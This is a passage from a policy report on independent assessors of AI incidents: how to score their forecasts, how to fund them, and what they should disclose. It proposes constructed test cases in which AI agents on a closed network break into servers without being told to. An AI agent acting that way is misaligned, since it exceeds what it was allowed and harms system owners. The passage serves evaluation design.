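The test separates good assessors from mediocre ones fairly well, though about one good assessor in eight would fail. It is less reliable if the ministry tests many candidates. If ten mediocre assessors, each right 70 per cent of the time, take the test, the chance that at least one passes is about two in three, so the winning candidate should take a second test. A test with few judgements gives much weaker evidence. If the ministry scored only five judgements and required four correct ones, a mediocre assessor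 would pass more than half the time.

Serious AI incidents are probably too rare to fill such a record. An assessor that investigated two a year would need ten years to reach 20, and by then its staff and the technology would have changed. The right answer may also remain in dispute, as the cause of the Hugging Face attack has.

A ministry could score smaller predictions instead:

- whether a particular government website has a weakness that an AI agent could exploit, which penetration testers can check;
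- whether a developer will confirm within 60 days that a set of suspicious posts came from its agents;
- whether a newly released model will get past a named safeguard in a test that others can repeat;
- whether an incident in the news will turn out to have involved an AI system at all.

The ministry should choose the questions, because an assessor could pick easy ones. It should also compare the assessor's score with that of a simple rule, such as predicting that nothing will change. That rule was nearly as accurate as FEWS NET's hunger forecasts. The ministry would learn more from probabilities than from yes-or-no answers. One common way to score them is to square the gap between the forecast and the outcome. A forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and the lowest average is the best. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25 every time, so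 an assessor who averages more than 0.25 has added nothing.

Attribution is harder to test this way, but Kalkar and colleagues describe a method from forensic science that could help. Forensic laboratories take proficiency tests, and where feasible the organisers can hide these from analysts among their ordinary cases. A university could do something similar with AI agents on a closed network. In some runs a person would order a break-in, and in others the agents would break in without being told to. The assessor would get the server logs, with or without the transcripts, and would have to identify which break-ins a person had ordered. Producing twenty cases this way might take months instead of a decade, and several governments could share the cost. However, constructed cases may be tidier than real ones, so a good score would show competence but wouldn't guarantee success in a real investigation.

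Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* gives a further reason to insist on scores. He argues that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices', and that experts are prone to much the same cognitive biases. This would be too pessimistic about a technical question, such as whether a server has a known flaw. It is more plausible for forecasts of what AI agents will do next year, where a forecaster's reputation is a poor substitute for a track record.

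### Illustration 3: losing a funder

An assessor with a good record can still close if its funding stops, as FEWS NET did for several months in 2025. Suppose an assessor has a budget of $20 million a year, about what the proposed international monitor would cost. If it accepts no more than 20 per cent from any one funder, it needs at least five funders, each giving at most $4 million.

If one of the five funders leaves, the assessor has $16 million left. At an average cost of $250,000 per employee, it would have to dismiss 16 of its 80 staff or find the money elsewhere. A reserve of $4 million would cover the gap for a year. An assessor that got 70 per cent of its money from one funder would lose $14 million and 56 staff if that funder left. The limit matters even if nobody leaves, because an assessor can more easily publish a finding that a funder hates if it can survive losing that funder.

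But five funders are not really enough. If one leaves, each of the other four provides 25 per cent of the remaining budget, which breaks the assessor's own rule. The assessor would need a grace period to find a replacement, or more funders from the start. With ten funders paying $2 million each, losing one would cut the budget by 10 per cent, and each of the others would then provide about 11 per cent of it.

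The limit protects the assessor only if the funders are also independent of one another. Two foundations whose wealth comes from shares in the same developer might both cut their grants when the share price falls, and the assessor would lose $8 million at once. Governments that are close allies might also cut their funding at the same time.

### Who should pay

The table compares four ways to pay an assessor.

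| Source of money | Main advantage | Main danger | Possible protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees from the developer under assessment | The company that creates the risk bears the cost | It can hire a milder assessor next time | A regulator chooses the assessor |
| A pooled fund or levy on developers | No single company chooses or pays its assessor | Developers can stop paying into a voluntary fund, and whoever runs it has great power over assessors | A legal duty to pay, and published rules for choosing assessors |
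| Philanthropy | It can start quickly and needs no new law | Donors change their priorities and may have their own ties to AI companies | A limit per funder, long grants and a reserve |
| Dues from client states | The governments that need the help have a say | States pay late or object to embarrassing findings | Several years' dues in advance, with no power over findings |

Direct fees have the worst record. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate the securities they were selling. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another, and investors bought risky mortgage debt with top ratings. Fees are less dangerous when the company being assessed doesn't choose the assessor. Britain's financial regulator, for example, can order an expert review of a firm and appoint the reviewer itself, while the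 firm pays.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) uses the example of Enron, an American company that collapsed in the early 2000s, to argue for a pooled fund. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, was earning millions in consulting fees from the company while checking its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client. Koivula and Tlaie want AI developers to pay into a common fund, perhaps 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate that the largest companies would each pay roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Assessors would have to stop working with a company after a set period.

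Under such a scheme, a developer could no longer punish an assessor by hiring another. But Andersen's conflict of interest came partly from selling consulting to Enron, which it audited, and a pool wouldn't stop an assessor from doing the same. After Enron collapsed, American law barred auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audited. Kalkar and colleagues want a similar rule for AI assessors, and a government could put one in its own contracts without waiting for a fund.

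Andersen also had access to Enron's accounts, while AI assessors often lack access to equivalent records. Pooling addresses the incentive to be lenient, but a developer that had paid its share could still refuse to show assessors the transcripts.

A voluntary pool would also depend on the developers as a group. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, could convene the founding members and provide the first money. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions on users' posts, illustrates the problem. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board's first six years, but the board still relies on Meta for further funding. A levy tied to capital spending would also shrink in a slump, even while the models stayed in use. Koivula and Tlaie acknowledge that competitors who pool money may also face questions under competition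 law, which is partly why they want an independent administrator.

Kalkar and colleagues would make payment compulsory, and there is precedent for this: American drug companies have paid fees towards the review of their products since 1992. An administrator with published rules and a committee of fixed-term members would choose the assessors. The rules would matter a great deal, because in a field this small these choices could determine which assessors survive. The fund would also keep a protected reserve for incident response and repeat tests, and neither the funders nor the original evaluators could veto its use. A government hit by an incident would find this reserve the most useful part of the proposal, because few ministries budget for one. But the proposal is written mainly for American legislators, and a foreign government would need an explicit right to ask for the money.

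The people who make these proposals have ties to organisations that could benefit from more money for assessors. Tlaie worked at SaferAI, which has since won part of the EU's evaluation work, and Kalkar and colleagues belong to organisations that promote or carry out evaluations. Their historical examples are still worth considering, because anyone can check what happened to Enron and the rating agencies.

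Philanthropy gives an assessor more freedom than its reputation for unreliability suggests, at least while a grant lasts. Adan and colleagues treat a grant as money the evaluator controls, because the donor can't withdraw it at will during the funded period. A technology company can withdraw free credits, so they treat those as only partly under the evaluator's control. A two-year grant may therefore be worth more to an assessor than credits of the same value, although the donor may not renew it.

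Dues from client states would be the most natural source of funding for an assessor that serves governments. Twenty states paying $200,000 each would raise $4 million, as much as the largest permitted funder gives in the illustration. West Africa's accident investigation agency has struggled to collect its dues, so an AI assessor shouldn't rely on dues alone. A non-state assessor could reasonably start with funding from several foundations, add state dues as it proves useful, and accept developers' money only through a fund the developers don't control.

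Insurers are unlikely to fund outside checks soon. Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* finds that regulation, liability and market expectations drive demand for these checks, which is still weak. It predicts that insurance will deal mainly with legal liability, so insurers might pay nothing when nobody could be sued over an incident.

### What an assessor should disclose

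An assessor should answer five questions at the front of every report, in language a minister can follow:

- **Who appointed it?** It should name whoever chose it, set its questions and dates, and could end its work. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to record a plan before testing starts and justify later changes, which would let readers see whether the questions became narrower along the way.
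- **Who can alter its text?** It should describe any redaction right, and any control over its notes. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, warn that too much control by a developer over an evaluator's access, notes or records could undermine the assessment or its credibility. METR (2026) set a useful example in March, when it disclosed that it had read an unredacted Anthropic risk report and discussed what Anthropic had removed from the public version.
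- **What could it not see?** It should list the missing records, models and interviews, and explain how each gap affects its conclusions. "Not enough evidence" should be an acceptable finding, so that nobody can get a better result by withholding records. The gap may be on the government's side. When Michigan's state auditor examined an algorithm at the unemployment agency, the agency depended on an outside contractor for the data and failed to provide complete information in time.
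- **Who pays?** It should publish each funder's name, amount and conditions, including free computing power and model use. It should also declare its staff's shares in developers and any other services it sells to them.
- **How did its past judgements score?** It should publish all of them, including the wrong ones, with who chose the questions and how a simple rule would have done. A new assessor should state plainly that it has no record yet.
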